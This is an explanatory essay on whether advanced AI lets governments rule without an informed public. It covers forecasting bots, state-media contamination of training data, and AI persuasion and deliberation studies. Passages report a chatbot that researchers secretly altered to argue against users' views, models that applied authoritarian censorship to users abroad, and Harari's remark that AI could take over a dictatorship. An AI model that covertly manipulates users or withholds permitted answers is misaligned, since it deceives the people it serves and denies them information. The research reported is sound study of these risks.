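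Drago and Laine want to keep governments dependent on their people. They call for technologies that keep people economically useful and help them compete with large companies. This could work for as long as people using AI do better work than AI alone. After that, employers would have to pay extra to keep people involved, and their competitors might not.

Governments could also require by law that people do certain jobs, even if that is less efficient. The most important of these jobs are probably those in which a person can stop a crime by the state by refusing to take part, such as that of an officer who must approve the use of force. Waiting for that approval would slow an army down, so a country might drop the requirement if it thought its enemies had none. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* therefore suggests that each country should insist that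 its rivals also keep people in control of their weapons. Countries could want this even if they distrust each other's soldiers, as long as they fear them less than machines without compassion.

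## Advanced AI and the need for what citizens know

A government that no longer needed its people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers might still need them for information about problems such as a cracking bridge, a new rule that is ruining farmers, or a governor who takes bribes. Earlier rulers learned of such problems from councils, newspapers, voters or complaints they monitored. If AI could supply this information, a government would have one less reason to keep its public informed and free to speak.

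### Scattered knowledge and Soviet planning

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody can bring together all the knowledge an economy uses. A shipper knows which boats will sail half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which house is about to fall vacant. Such facts change daily, and people often act on them without being able to put them into words. Prices let others benefit from this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though few of them know why the price rose.

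Soviet planners tried to manage without market prices. The economy made millions of different goods. Planners matched supplies to needs for thousands of groups of products, and could not do all the calculations. Faster calculation would not have been enough, because people also had reasons to mislead the planners. A factory manager who revealed spare capacity got a higher target the next year, so managers hid it. The 1937 census counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Stalin expected. The government suppressed the result and had several of the statisticians shot.

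By the 1960s the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who had defended socialist planning against Hayek, thought a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar argument about machine learning, writing that the desire to concentrate all information in one place, the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century". Farrell (2023) quotes and attacks this sentence in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, but von Knebel, like Harari, expects AI to help autocrats process information and make decisions.

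Harari has since become less confident. According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of his later book, he thinks totalitarian systems send the centre more information than it can handle and lack ways to correct its mistakes. He also thinks AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he points out that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the courts and the press.

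AI weakens Hayek's argument. Payment records, cameras and satellites now capture much of what only a shipper or shopkeeper used to know, and a model can learn from these records without anyone putting the knowledge into words. But some useful knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. For example, before the farmers of Xiaogang secretly divided their land, there was no record of how much more they would grow by doing so.

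### Forecasts without a public

AI can already provide some of the judgement that leaders used to get from open debate. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points in spring 2025.

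A ruler could therefore ask an AI system in private what would happen if he cut the bread subsidy, and get an answer about as good as an expert panel's. This lowers V, the value of an informed and empowered public, in the summary condition given earlier.

However, these bots could read news that reporters had been free to write, and the organisers could check each forecast against what happened. A ruler who jails reporters leaves his forecasting system with less news to read. If his officials also falsify reports of what happened, he can't tell whether its forecasts were right. He also can't learn what people want from a forecast unless someone has asked them and they have answered honestly.

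### When frightened people misreport

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that machine learning will not solve dictators' problem of bad information. Officials falsify figures that affect their careers, as they did with harvests during China's famine, and a model trained on false figures will repeat the errors. Models can also reinforce their own mistakes. For example, if software sends more police to one district, the police will record more crime there, and the software will then send even more. Democracies have this problem too, but people there can criticise the software openly.

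A hypothetical example shows why more data may not help. Suppose a ruler's AI reads everything people write in three provinces and finds that 4 percent of people in each express discontent:

| Province | People who are discontented | Share of them who hide it | People who express discontent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| B | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| C | 40% | 90% | 4% |

No program can tell from these posts alone that province C is close to revolt. The figure of 4 percent would be accurate to within about 1.2 points with a sample of 1,000 people and 0.04 points with a million, but the ruler would still not know how many people were hiding their views. If people in province C then became less afraid, so that only half of the discontented hid their views, the share speaking out would jump to 20 percent without anyone having changed their mind.

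The political scientist Eddie Yang tested for a related problem in censorship software. Farrell explains that Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a Chinese social media company's own model for detecting politically sensitive content. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes Yang's argument that more repression leaves less information in the training data, which makes the AI perform worse. Performance fell most in crises, when people start writing things they had kept to themselves. Training on more censored posts hardly helped.

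Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter did help, because they showed the model how people write when they are less afraid. Yang (2024) concludes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that open countries may unintentionally make censors more effective. Soviet-bloc countries similarly relied on outside information when they based the prices in their trade with one another on those in capitalist markets.

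Yang tested how well a model could find forbidden posts, which is easier than measuring opinion. A model can learn from foreign posts what discontent sounds like, but not how many people in province C feel it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still lists the shortage of useful data in repressive states among the inherent limits of AI censorship. Newer language models were trained on a great deal of uncensored text, so they are probably better at recognising discontent than the model Yang tested, but they still can't count people who stay silent.

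A ruler may also be able to manage without this knowledge. One reader of Farrell's article objected that the Communist Party had governed China since 1949 without especially good information about public opinion. The model by Gehlbach and colleagues supports this objection, since a ruler who can easily send out his security forces every time does not need to know who is sincere. Bad data may therefore limit AI's ability to help a dictator govern well more than its ability to keep him in power.

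### What people's behaviour reveals

Behaviour is harder to fake than opinion. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who then led the Communist Party in Liaoning province and later became China's premier, told the American ambassador that economic output figures were "man-made". He preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. The economist Luis Martínez later compared countries' official growth figures with how bright they looked from space at night. He estimated that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35 percent, so they would report true growth of 4 percent as 5.4 percent.

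With such data, rulers could learn much of what they need to know about harvests, output and some kinds of corruption. Satellite images could have shown Mao's government in 1959 that the fields had produced less than officials expected. Software that compared a governor's spending with his salary might find bribes that no villager dared to report.

Behavioural data are much less useful for measuring support. The discontented people in province C go to work, buy bread and attend the parade like everyone else. Their behaviour shows what they do while they are afraid, but the ruler needs to know what they would do if they saw a crowd forming. People also change their behaviour once they learn it counts against them. The University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* describes how they can evade AI surveillance with coded language and small changes in habits.

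A government that doesn't know how much people will tolerate may find out by going too far. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a cycle in which China's government tightens controls, meets a backlash and then abruptly loosens them. Its example is the sudden end of the Covid restrictions in late 2022. Even a government that knows about a problem may not act on it, as in the Bengal famine of 1943.

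### State media in the text that AI learns from

Censorship and propaganda also affect what AI tells everyone else. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with articles that China's government had scripted or distributed through an official study app. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so AI companies could not remove most of this text by blocking those sites.

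The researchers tested whether such text affects a model's answers by giving Llama 2, a small open model, extra training on news articles scripted by the government. After 6,400 articles, it answered Chinese-language questions about China's politics more favourably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects had a smaller effect.

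Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, the less free a country's media, the more the models' answers in that language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. This cross-country result is only a correlation, and the commercial models tested are now old, but Waight and colleagues have repeated the main tests on newer ones.

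A citizen who turns to a foreign chatbot to escape state media may therefore still get some of its content. Fortune (2026) also describes a problem that a report by the Oversight Board calls "censorship-by-proxy", in which American models sometimes behaved as though authoritarian countries' restrictions applied to users elsewhere.

### How well AI changes people's minds

A government that can cheaply change people's opinions has less reason to change its policies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how good AI is at this. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a chat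 about something unrelated to politics:

| Persuader | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching and practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI, in the studies with debaters | 13.9 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which were false.

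In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers. The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found AI more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

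Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied chatbots in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unaltered chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about it. The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved support by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

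The two studies are compatible, because an argument can only persuade people who encounter it. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned. But low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that secret persuasion moved people who received an argument by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The secret arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of their effect may also have faded before the final survey.

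Users rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that altered its chatbot this way could therefore lose customers, and outside auditors could detect the change by comparing the chatbot's answers over time.

A government that licenses every chatbot has less to fear, because users can't easily switch and it can ban the auditors. It could also make open persuasion compulsory, such as by requiring pupils or officials to discuss its policies with an AI. China already has an app for teaching Xi Jinping's political ideas. People might discount persuasion they know is official, and the government would have to repeat it as the effects faded. Neither study tested people who rarely hear the other side, so AI might persuade them more or less than it did the participants.

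In the summary condition, successful persuasion lowers both R, what a ruler expects to lose to the public, and T, his expected loss from revolt. It also makes public opinion less informative. If AI has talked farmers into approving of a policy, a ruler can learn little from their approval about whether the policy is ruining them.

### AI as a help to citizens

An AI that can make 37 claims in a conversation can also inform people, if the claims are true. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that about 13 percent of eligible British voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 election. In their experiments,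 talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge as much as doing their own internet searches.

AI might also help large groups discuss a problem. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) notes that citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members, because they need trained staff, venues and pay for participants. AI can summarise thousands of comments, translate them and find points of agreement, at little extra cost per person. In a British experiment (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), an AI wrote statements meant to express a group's common ground. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards.

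Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried something similar on a larger scale in early 2025. Almost 8,000 residents proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's proposals online, and AI helped sort and summarise the results. More than 2,000 ideas received at least 80 percent support, which is far more agreement than local politics would suggest. But these residents chose to take part, and agreeing with an idea is easier than agreeing to pay for it. Enríquez and colleagues also warn that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views.

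Some people have views to contribute but lack the vocabulary of official debate. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals for AI that explains official language and helps people turn their experiences into arguments. AI can also help reporters check on officials. The California news organisation CalMatters uses it to transcribe legislative hearings, and links them to a database of votes and donations. This makes it much easier to check whether a legislator who received money from an industry then voted in its favour.

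The same tools can overwhelm a government with fake opinions. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many were easy to spot because they used the same wording, but AI can word each one differently. Officials who can't tell real comments from fake ones have a good excuse to ignore them all. Even a well-informed public needs some power to make officials respond. For example, the government was free to do nothing when residents of Kananga told it about erosion.

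### Handing over judgement

People who let AI do their thinking may lose the ability to do it themselves. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those who practised without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. Another version of the chatbot gave hints instead of answers, and pupils who used it did about as well on the exam as those who practised without AI.

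Judging a government differs from solving equations, and few people seem to let AI decide how they vote. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026. But the Turkish experiment supports the principle, proposed by Enríquez and colleagues, that AI should help citizens find information and express their views but leave the judgement to them. Companies may find this principle hard to follow because many users prefer agreement and quick answers.

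Citizens' knowledge also depends on people whose job is to find things out. Farrell argues that AI's answers rely on knowledge that people produce together, in institutions such as science, and that AI companies may weaken these institutions by taking what they produce. If readers get their news from chatbots and stop paying newspapers, newspapers will employ fewer reporters to discover anything new. AI can search a million public records for signs of fraud, but a clerk who has seen her superior forge a record still needs somebody she trusts enough to tell.
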